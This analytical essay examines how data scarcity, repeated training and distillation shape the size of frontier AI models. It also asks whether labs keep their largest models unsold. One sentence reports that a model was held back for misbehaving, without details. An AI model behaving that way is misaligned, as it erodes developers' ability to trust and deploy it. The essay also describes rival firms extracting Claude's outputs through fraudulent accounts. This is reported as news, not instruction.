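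Villalobos and colleagues expected training runs to catch up with the supply of text in about 2028, and very probably by 2032. By then a compute-optimal run would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP and 400 trillion tokens, counting some repeated text. If labs overtrained their models fivefold, using five times as many tokens per parameter, the shortage would come a year earlier, at only 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Labs overtrain to keep the models they sell small, but for a fixed amount of compute, fivefold overtraining requires 2.2 times as many tokens in total. Scarce data is therefore a problem for mid-sized models too, and a lab that can't find the extra tokens has less reason to choose a smaller model.

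### Repeating the text

The standard work on repetition is by Muennighoff and colleagues, who in 2023 trained models on the same text many times, in runs of up to about 10²² FLOP. They found that up to four passes over a dataset work almost as well as the same amount of fresh text, and that further passes are worth less and less. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, give the formula for the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

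D_eff = U × (1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* determines how quickly repeated text loses its value. Lovelace and colleagues found an R\* of about 14 in one set of their own runs. At that value, four passes over a dataset are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and no number of passes is worth more than one pass over 15 times as much.

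The limit of four passes does not apply to every dataset. Yan (2026), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, finds that the number of passes that are almost as useful as training on new data depends on the dataset's size and distribution, so a frontier lab may be able to repeat its text more often than a small experiment suggests. The proof covers linear regression, a much simpler kind of learning, but tests on language models support the finding.

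A more serious problem is that, under this formula, another pass over the data can never make a model worse. In practice, a model eventually overfits, meaning it memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Kim and colleagues note that when Muennighoff's group fitted the formula, they left out most of the runs in which this happened.

Lovelace and colleagues kept such runs. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. They then took the loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, counted every repeated token as if it were fresh, and added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is

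P × R × N/U

P is a constant that depends on how the lab trains, and N is the number of parameters. Models overfit more when they are larger or have less unique text. In the full version, doubling the number of extra passes more than doubles the penalty, so beyond some point a lab does better to spend additional compute on a larger model and make fewer passes.

Muennighoff and colleagues had instead recommended smaller models and more passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the constants in the underlying loss formula, which Muennighoff's group took from Hoffmann's runs. Those constants explained only 71 percent of the variation among Muennighoff's single-pass runs, while constants fitted to those runs explained 99 percent. With the refitted constants, Muennighoff's formula also favors larger models.

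### A rule for dividing the shortage

Nesov bases his treatment of scarce data on the May 2026 paper by Lovelace and colleagues. He takes it to suggest that a lab should make up for a data shortage equally by repeating the data and by enlarging the model. If a compute-optimal model needs s times as many tokens as exist, the lab should make the model √s times larger and train it for √s passes over the available data. Total compute stays the same because the larger model trains on √s times fewer tokens, counting repeats.

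Lovelace and colleagues don't state this rule, but their experiments can be used to check it. For three combinations of data and compute, they trained the model that would be best if repeated text were as good as fresh text, and the one their law predicted would be best. The table also shows what an equal split would give. Lower perplexity is better.

| Unique tokens | Training compute | Best if repeats were as good as fresh text | Recommended by Lovelace and colleagues | Equal split | Change in perplexity from following the recommendation |
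|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 280 million parameters, 12 passes | 700 million, 5 passes | 970 million, 3.5 passes | 25.3 to 22.9 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 390 million parameters, 8 passes | 700 million, 5 passes | 1.1 billion, 2.8 passes | 19.0 to 18.5 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 700 million parameters, 10 passes | 2.2 billion, 3 passes | 2.2 billion, 3.2 passes | 20.4 to 17.7 |

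The larger model did better every time. An equal split matches the recommendation almost exactly at the highest compute budget, but at the two lower budgets it gives a model about 40 to 60 percent too large. It is a decent rule of thumb, at least for tiny models.

The right size also depends on how a lab trains. Weight decay, a standard technique, pulls parameters toward zero during training, which makes memorizing harder. Increasing it tenfold reduced P by about 70 percent, so repeating data did less harm and large models were less necessary. With 500 million unique tokens and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the recommendation changed from 5 billion parameters and two passes over the data to 2.5 billion and four passes, and perplexity improved from 18.2 to 16.6. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) raises a related objection that such laws give suboptimal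 advice because they keep training settings fixed as models grow.

### How far a larger model helps

If the amount of text is fixed, adding parameters eventually stops helping. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) proposes a law in which every dataset has a best model size, beyond which the lowest achievable loss rises even with unlimited compute. The law predicted held-out results better than the alternatives in 16 of 18 tests, including tests on five published sets of language-model runs. But Bryant and Liu stress that its constants hold only for a given way of training.

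Kim and colleagues show how much the training method matters. They used only 200 million tokens of web text and put no limit on compute. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes separately for each size. The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value, and with it the loss fell steadily up to 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times the Chinchilla size for that much text. The results fit

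L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. So larger models kept getting better, but by less and less. The 1.4-billion-parameter model was already within 0.04 of the limit of 3.43 that an infinitely large one would approach.

Training several models separately and averaging their predictions, known as ensembling, worked better than enlarging one model. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the limit for a single model of any size. Standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the estimated limit for ensembles of larger models. In a more practical test, an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens of math text also beat standard training on the full 73 billion.

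This complicates the argument that scarce data leads to giant models. Running an ensemble takes as much compute as running all its members, so a lab would want to compress it before selling it. Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement. Under this approach, a lab trains many more parameters in total but neither trains nor sells a very large model.

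A lab could also run each token through the same layers several times, which uses more compute without adding parameters. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tested this on small datasets. With ten passes over the text, enlarging the model eventually raised the loss, and reusing layers postponed that point. With fresh text or only four passes, running the layers once or twice worked best. The technique may therefore be an alternative to larger models when data is very scarce, but it offers little at the roughly two passes that Nesov forecasts for 2028.

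### The 2028 model

Nesov's largest adjustment for data in the next few years is in his projection for 2028. He assumes a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and a sparsity ratio of 30:1, for which he puts the compute-optimal ratio at 240 tokens per active parameter. The compute-optimal size is then

N = √(2 × 10²⁸ / (6 × 240)) ≈ 3.7 trillion active parameters

Training it would take 240 times as many tokens as active parameters, or about 900 trillion tokens, which is 4.5 times his supply of 200 trillion. The shortage can be split equally between training a larger model on fewer tokens and repeating the data, each by a factor of about 2.1 (the square root of 4.5). The model would then have 7.9 trillion active parameters and make 2.1 passes over the data. At a 30:1 ratio of total to active parameters, it would have about 240 trillion parameters in total.

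The choice of rule greatly changes the size of the model. If the lab only repeated the text, it would keep the model at 3.7 trillion active and 112 trillion total parameters and make 4.5 passes. If it only enlarged the model, it would make a single pass with 16.7 trillion active and 500 trillion total parameters, more than Nesov thinks the hardware of 2028 could serve quickly. More than half of the 240 trillion total parameters in his forecast therefore come from the decision to enlarge the model rather than only repeat the text.

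There is very little evidence for that decision at this scale. The experiments in the table used only dense models and at most 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billionth of the 2028 budget, and they covered shortages of 8 to 12 times, not 4.5. Nesov writes that the paper can be taken to "vaguely suggest" an equal split, and in an earlier comment he called its measurements not very convincing for frontier runs. He finds about five passes plausible mainly because other work on repetition gives similar numbers.

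By Muennighoff's rule of thumb, four passes over the same data work almost as well as one pass over four times as much new data, so a lab could make up for most of the shortage by repeating data instead of enlarging the model. This would save a lot on serving, because the model would have half as many active parameters as the enlarged one. Lovelace's law covers only the loss after training, so it leaves this saving out.

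Labs may also use less compute than assumed, which would shrink the data shortage. If the 2028 run used 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, in line with Anthropic's disclosure of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would need only 1.2 times the available data. If the compute estimate were instead reduced based on a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5, the run would need 2.1 times the available data. In both cases, the shortage would increase the model's size much less.

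### Why sparse models run short sooner

Abnar and colleagues and Sarkar and colleagues found that, at a given compute budget, the best sparse model has fewer active parameters than the best dense one. The sparse model therefore trains on more text. Using Nesov's ratios of tokens to active parameters, 200 trillion tokens are enough for a dense model trained with 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. For sparse models, they are enough for only 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP when the ratio of total to active parameters is 8:1, and 10²⁷ FLOP when it is 30:1.

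The table applies his rules to the 2028 budget at each sparsity ratio.

| Sparsity ratio | Tokens needed | Shortage | Active parameters | Total parameters | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 365 trillion | 1.8 times | 12.3 trillion | 12.3 trillion | 1.4 |
| 8:1 | 632 trillion | 3.2 times | 9.4 trillion | 75 trillion | 1.8 |
| 30:1 | 894 trillion | 4.5 times | 7.9 trillion | 236 trillion | 2.1 |

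The 30:1 model would be the best of the three if data were unlimited, but its advantage shrinks when data is scarce, as Nesov acknowledges. A lab short of data might prefer a lower ratio. At 8:1, the same budget produces a model with less than a third as many total parameters as at 30:1.

Each repetition of the data may also harm sparse models more than dense ones. Jha and colleagues compared dense and mixture-of-experts models with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters. They trained every model on about 20 tokens per active parameter but varied how many of those tokens were unique. The dense models' loss rose slightly at eight passes over the data. The sparse models began to get worse at four passes, and by 32 they had become worse than the dense ones. The damage depended on total rather than active parameters. For example, a dense model with 200 million parameters responded to repetition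 much like sparse models with 158 million and 244 million total parameters.

Part of the explanation seems to be that the router settles early. A tenth of the way through training, it sent 60 percent of test tokens to the same expert as at the previous check, and by the end it sent more than 95 percent to the same expert. Each expert therefore keeps training on the same small share of a repeated dataset and becomes too specialized.

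This weakens the case for a 30:1 model trained on repeated text. The size of the effect can be roughly illustrated with the simple penalty P × R × N/U, using the P of 0.023 that Lovelace and colleagues found for standard weight decay. If N counts only active parameters, the penalty for Nesov's 2028 model is just 0.001. If N counts total parameters, as Jha's results suggest it should, the penalty is 0.03, about as large as the difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The true penalty could be very different, because P was estimated from models about 200,000 times smaller.

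Labs can reduce the damage from repeating data. Jha and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training, let sparse models outperform dense ones even beyond 64 passes. Mixing repeated text with fresh text on similar subjects also helped, though no method fully matched fresh data. Making 2.1 passes over the data stays below the point where repetition clearly hurt their sparse models' performance. But larger and sparser models got worse sooner, and the biggest one they trained had a ratio of only 8.5:1. Nesov's projection for 2031, with 3.9 passes at 30:1, looks riskier.

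### Extending the supply

Under Nesov's rule, more data makes the best model for a given budget smaller. With 400 trillion unique tokens instead of 200 trillion, the 2028 model would have 5.6 trillion active and 167 trillion total parameters, about 30 percent fewer. But more data also makes large training runs more worthwhile, so labs might use more compute for pretraining, which would make models larger again.

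The simplest way to get more text is to filter less strictly. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* reports that up to ten passes over heavily filtered text can beat one pass over a set ten times larger, as long as the lab adjusts its training method. But in small runs by Jha and colleagues, a single pass over unfiltered text beat 32 passes over the strictly filtered part, and they think something in between is probably best. A lab with a great deal of compute would therefore move on to lower-quality text before repeating its best text dozens of times, and the extra text would reduce its need for a larger model.

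Text written by models, called synthetic data, could add far more. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. For comparison, they estimate that ten million people writing full time would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. They describe the evidence on training with synthetic data as mixed. Such training works well in math, programming and games, where a program can check the output. Elsewhere, models trained repeatedly on generated text can stop reproducing the full variety of human writing, though mixing in human text reduces the problem.

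Developers already use synthetic data on a large scale. The American company Arcee trained Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model, on 17 trillion tokens, of which more than 8 trillion were synthetic, most of them web text. For Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia had a model rewrite web pages using five prompts, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. These figures measure how much text developers can generate, but not how much it helps. Kim and colleagues measured a gain in a closely related experiment, in which they trained a new 300-million-parameter model to imitate another of the same size. The new model reached a lower loss without any additional human text.

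Rewriting existing text probably favors mid-sized models. It provides the extra tokens that overtraining needs, and it doesn't require a giant model, since Nvidia used a 30-billion-parameter model to do it. Rewriting presumably adds new wording but few new facts, so a model may benefit less from rewritten text than from fresh text. Jha and colleagues cite work by Kazdan's group as evidence that repetition does more damage to larger models. If a rewritten page acts partly as a duplicate, larger models would gain the least from it. By contrast, synthetic data that only a very strong model can produce, such as difficult proofs, gives a lab a reason to train a large model even if it sells a smaller one.

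Villalobos and colleagues report that Muennighoff's group made up for losing as much as 75 percent of its text by adding code. But a reader of Nesov's projection cites a study in which a token of code reduced loss only about half as much as a token of natural language. Images are equivalent to roughly 300 trillion tokens of text and video to roughly 1,350 trillion, but Villalobos and colleagues doubted that they would be enough to prevent a shortage. Nesov's 200 trillion tokens already include some of this material, so adding all of it to his figure would count some of it twice.

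Private data is the hardest source to assess. Social media and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, and Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using them would delay a shortage by about a year and a half. They don't expect any lab to get all of this data, because many companies control it and training on private messages would seriously violate users' privacy. AI companies can also train on their own customers' conversations and code where their terms allow it. One of Nesov's readers points out that coding tools sold below cost could bring in a lot of this data, and that outsiders don't know how large the labs' collections are. A company with a large enough private collection would face a smaller shortage than Nesov assumes, and could train a smaller model than his rule recommends.

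## Whether distillation keeps the largest models unsold

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both sold the largest models they are known to have finished, apart from a few they held back for reasons other than distillation. A lab might instead keep its very large models unsold and sell only mid-sized models distilled from them, if the smaller models could learn most of what the larger ones can do. Distillation does make small models better, but experiments suggest that a mid-sized model seldom needs a very large teacher.

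### Two ways to learn from a teacher

Suppose a training text reads "She poured milk into her tea." In ordinary pretraining, the model learns after "her" only that "tea" was right. A teacher might give "coffee" a probability of 45 percent, "tea" 35 percent and "bowl" 5 percent. One form of distillation trains the student to match these probabilities by minimizing

−Σ p_T(a) · log p_S(a)

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, where p_T is the teacher's probability for a and p_S is the student's. The student learns from a single position that "coffee" would have been at least as likely and that "laptop" would have been very unlikely. The lab needs access to only some of the teacher's probabilities. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) used those for the top 16 candidates at each position in its experiments.

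In the other main form of distillation, the teacher writes text, such as worked solutions or computer code. The lab throws out the bad examples and trains the student on the rest as if a person had written them. This works without the teacher's probabilities, so a company can do it with answers bought from a competitor. But the student trains only on situations the teacher gets into, so it gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes.

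A newer method called on-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write while the teacher scores every token. *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual score as log p_T − log p_S, where p_T and p_S are the probabilities the teacher and student give the token. If the student gives a token a probability of 50 percent and the teacher gives it 10 percent, the score is −1.6, and training makes that token less likely. This feedback is much more detailed than in ordinary RL on math problems, which gives one score for a whole solution.

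### Who pays for the teacher

The largest controlled study of the probability-matching form is by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. The researchers, at Apple and Oxford, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Their results fit a law that, with one factor abbreviated to g, is

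L_S = L_T + g · (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the pretraining losses of the student and the teacher, N_S is the student's size, and D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on. The second term measures how far the student falls short of imitating its teacher. The teacher's size and training data affect L_S only through L_T.

Whether distillation is worthwhile depends on which costs the lab counts. With the usual approximations, the total compute is

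6 · N_S · D_S + 2 · N_T · D_S + 6 · N_T · D_T

The terms cover training the student, running the teacher over the student's text, and training the teacher on its own D_T tokens. If the teacher already exists, or will be used for several students, distillation gives a better student than ordinary training up to an amount of compute that rises with the student's size. Beyond that amount, ordinary training does as well. If the teacher has to be trained for just one student, ordinary training is always better.

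These results make it hard to justify training a very large model only as a teacher. Suppose distillation halved the compute needed to train a student that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP, Anthropic's stated limit for most of its 2026 models. A teacher that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as Nesov now considers possible for Fable 5, would need six such students to save as much compute as its own training used. At Nesov's original figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, it would need 26. The saving of half is only an illustration, and both counts leave out the compute needed to run the teacher.

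Running the teacher can also take more compute than training the student. The ratio is N_T/(3N_S), where N_T and N_S are the active parameter counts of the teacher and student. It is about 26 for a student with 100 billion active parameters and the teacher with 7.9 trillion that Nesov projects for 2028. A lab could store the teacher's probabilities and reuse them for other students, but it would more likely use such a teacher only for a small amount of valuable text.

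Busbridge and colleagues point out that selling the teacher also helps pay for it. By their figures, the lab with the best reason to distill is one that would train and sell the large model anyway. But their study covers only pretraining loss on ordinary web text. The comparison with ordinary training is less relevant when a teacher can write correct solutions to very hard problems, because a lab may be unable to get such text elsewhere. Distillation is also more attractive if fresh text is scarce, since ordinary training needs a lot of it to catch up.

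### Why a stronger teacher can make a worse student

In the law, a better teacher has a lower loss, L_T, which lowers the student's loss. But the factor g rises as L_T falls, because a strong teacher's predictions are harder for a small student to imitate. Past some point, the second effect outweighs the first and the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that when the compute for both training and running the teacher is counted, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student.

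Experiments on reasoning in 2026 gave similar results. Bao and colleagues used RL to train five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on math problems, then used each one to teach students of all five sizes. The smallest student reached 40.8 percent on the test with the 3-billion-parameter teacher, but only 39.0 percent with the 7-billion and 37.7 percent with the 14-billion. The largest student's peak score rose from 77.7 percent with the smallest teacher to 87.3 percent with a teacher its own size. In general, increasing the teacher's size stopped helping once the teacher was about as large as its student.

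Among teachers with the same test score, smaller ones produced better students. By the fitted formula, doubling a teacher's size without changing its score gives the student about a fifth more errors, as long as the teacher is no larger than the student. Whenever the teacher was smaller than the student, the student outperformed it. A lab could therefore run RL on a small model and distill its skill into a large one, which would make large models cheaper to finish training.

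*Beyond Passive Imitation* reports a less extreme case, in which a 1.7-billion-parameter student improved about as much on two math tests with a 4-billion-parameter teacher as with a 14-billion-parameter one. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that on a fixed compute budget, a bigger teacher leaves less compute for training the student.

All these models are tiny by frontier standards, and most of the tests are in math, so the exact ratios may not hold for frontier models. If they do, a mid-sized product would benefit from a teacher up to a few times its size. That gives labs a reason to train a model of perhaps a few trillion parameters, but little reason to train one of several hundred trillion. A lab could still distill a model that large in stages, first into a large model and then into a mid-sized one, though each step adds cost.

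### Meta's Behemoth

Llama 4 Behemoth is the clearest example of a very large model announced as a teacher for smaller ones. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) lists it at 288 billion active parameters and nearly 2 trillion in total. In April 2025, Meta released two models distilled from it, each with 17 billion active parameters. The larger, Maverick, has 400 billion parameters in total.

Meta trained Maverick by codistillation, in which the student model learns from the teacher while the teacher is still training. The teacher, Behemoth, had to make predictions about its training text anyway, so Maverick could learn from them with little extra compute. Running a finished Behemoth over the same text would have taken 5.6 times as much compute as training Maverick. Maverick learned from a mix of Behemoth's probabilities and the actual next tokens, in proportions that changed during training.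 Meta reported "substantial quality improvements" but gave no comparison with an undistilled Maverick.

Behemoth seems to have been sized more for training than for low serving costs. The online notes *llama 4* put its training data at over 30 trillion tokens, or a little more than 100 per active parameter. This is close to the 120 that Nesov considers compute-optimal at a similar sparsity.

But Meta planned to release Behemoth. In April it said it was "not yet releasing" the model because training was unfinished. By May, according to Crouse (2025) in *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*, it had postponed the launch to an unspecified date in the fall, while critics inside and outside the company asked whether large models had stopped improving. According to the notes in *llama 4*, Meta eventually cancelled the model because it performed poorly. Behemoth therefore shows that a company will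 build a 2-trillion-parameter model partly to teach smaller ones, but not that it would decline to sell such a model if it worked well.

### What the other labs have disclosed

Labs disclose that they distill models more readily than they disclose how they made any particular product. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that frontier labs "routinely distill their own models" to make cheaper versions for customers, but doesn't name any Claude model made this way. Busbridge and colleagues cite a 2024 paper as evidence that distillation during pretraining produced better models in Google's Gemma and Gemini families. They also cite a study that found distillation gave worse models than ordinary training.

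OpenAI sells two models that may be teacher and student. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. Neither model's size is public, but Sol's lower price suggests it has fewer active parameters.

The table uses figures from two articles by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The scores are on the firm's overall index, and the costs are what a customer pays for an average task on that index.

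| Model | Released in 2026 | Output price per million tokens | Cost per task, relative to GPT-6 Astra | Score, relative to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | $50 | 100% | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $10 | 32% | 5 points lower |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September | $10 | 22% | 1 point lower |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | $10 | about 15% | Level |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | $40 | – | 5 points higher |

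Within about two months, the cheaper line caught up with a model that had been OpenAI's best. OpenAI could have achieved this by training Sol on Astra's output, but also through more RL or better pretraining, so the result isn't evidence that OpenAI distilled Sol.

The cost figure also doesn't measure how much smaller Sol is. Sol's ordinary token prices are a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists its price for reused input at a tenth of Astra's. With a mix of ordinary tokens and reused input, Sol's cost per task could be 15 percent of Astra's even if both models used the same number of tokens. The prices also include a profit margin that OpenAI can set differently for each model.

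The match is also limited to the overall score. On Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, GPT-6.1 Sol scored two points below GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower still, mainly because it more often left out key facts when answering questions about code. A customer who needs that kind of work would still have a reason to pay for Astra.

The gap between the best Astra and the best Sol available at each time went from five points to one and back to five. It was narrow in late September partly because OpenAI had no newer Astra on sale. Schenck (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* that the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra for misbehaving. OpenAI then released a better Astra at a 20 percent lower price, alongside the Sol that had caught up with the old one. It probably would not have done that if it wanted to keep its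 large model unsold and use it only to train smaller ones. Competition from its own cheaper model seems to have made OpenAI improve the expensive one faster.

Other cases of unsold or withdrawn very large models can also be explained without distillation. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its capabilities, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 when it had a far cheaper alternative.

### Imitation by rivals

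A lab that sells its best model also sells text that competitors can train on. At $25 per million output tokens, a trillion tokens cost $25 million, plus the cost of input. Nesov first assumed that Mythos 5's pretraining run used roughly 200,000 H100s for three months, which would cost about $880 million at $2 an hour each. A run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $200 million. A competitor could therefore buy a trillion output tokens for 3 to 12 percent of the cost of the model's final training run, before paying for input.

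Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of this kind of copying. In February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it told US senators that Alibaba had run nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). By September it had counted close to 200 million exchanges over five campaigns and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, as Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) reports.

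These campaigns probably produced less than a trillion tokens, because 200 million exchanges would have to average 5,000 tokens each to reach that total. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, it collected about 300 billion tokens, worth $7.5 million at the same price. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation, three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) refer only to "billions of tokens" and add that the companies saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

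That is far too little text to pretrain a frontier model, which takes tens of trillions of tokens, but it can be a lot for later training. Rivals also wanted more than answers. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished responses and grade other answers, so that Claude could serve as the scorer in reinforcement learning.

How much distillation helped the six Chinese companies is disputed. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the "critical core" of the companies' model development and argue that it shortened schedules and cut costs. But their advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1, so either the dates are wrong or the agencies mean later versions. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures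 don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. Tian Feng, who once headed a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, responds in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) that distillation is a standard technique and that the accusations are meant to hold China back.

The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, yet its later Kimi K3.1 Pro is the largest open model. Distillation may have replaced some of the work of training a good model, but Moonshot evidently still thought it needed a large base.

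### Whether copying is a reason not to sell

In principle, distillation reduces the reward for building a very large model, because rivals can catch up sooner and undercut its price. It also gives a lab a reason to keep the model private, since outsiders can't query a model that isn't for sale. Imitators switch to new models quickly. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

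But keeping the model private means giving up a lot of revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026 was $30 billion, or $2.5 billion a month, which is more than either estimate above for a large training run. Only part of this is profit, and it came from all of the company's models, but a lead of even a few months can be worth a lot. Selling only a student model wouldn't prevent copying, because rivals could distill the student. The largest reported campaign targeted Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which are probably smaller than the Mythos line, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

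So far, labs have responded mainly by restricting who can buy. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It has tightened its checks on the types of account that copiers most often abused, built systems to detect suspicious patterns, and shared its findings with other labs. It is also working on ways to make Claude's output less useful for training without making it worse for customers. Similarly, the three agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers, which could hurt honest customers if a lab misidentifies them. *米当局、中国AI6社が米国製AIを「産業規模で蒸留」と警告 OpenAIとアンソロピックも遮断を公表* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that OpenAI, too, has announced that it blocked access by suspected copiers.

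These measures are unlikely to stop all copying. Martindale thinks labs may be able to block direct attacks fairly easily but will have more trouble with companies that buy other users' conversations (*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). Even so, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale four months after publishing its first accusations. Copying has made labs choosier about their customers, but there is little sign that it has stopped them from selling their largest models.

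### How to tell whether labs keep giants

Outsiders can see only part of what labs train. Anthropic's statement about 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, concerned models it had released, so it doesn't rule out a much larger teacher that the company never sold. The most useful disclosure would be the compute and parameter count of each lab's largest completed run, whether or not the model went on sale. If, for a year or more, a lab's largest trained model remained several times larger than the largest one it sold, "trained and kept" would be the better description. A gap of a few months could be the time needed for RL and safety testing.

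A lab would also have to disclose why it didn't sell the model and what it used it for. If a very large model spent most of its computing time generating training data or scoring smaller models' outputs, that would support the distillation explanation. A model that failed its safety tests or performed badly would not support it, even if the lab made some use of it to train smaller models.

Without such disclosures, the behavior of smaller models provides some indirect evidence. If a lab's mid-sized model suddenly beat everything the lab had on sale, an unreleased teacher could explain it. GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't fit this pattern, because OpenAI released a stronger Astra with it. Li's comparison of wrong answers about obscure facts might also help identify students, since a model trained on a teacher's output may pick up the teacher's mistakes. But the test requires questioning both models, so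 it can't identify an unreleased teacher.

The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published each include an unreleased model from November 2026 with a lower loss than anything the company sold. The curves don't show how large these two models are. If these models or close successors go on sale in the first half of 2027, that would fit the pattern of 2026. If only cheaper models appear, and they keep improving, that would be the best evidence yet that labs have started keeping their largest models for themselves.
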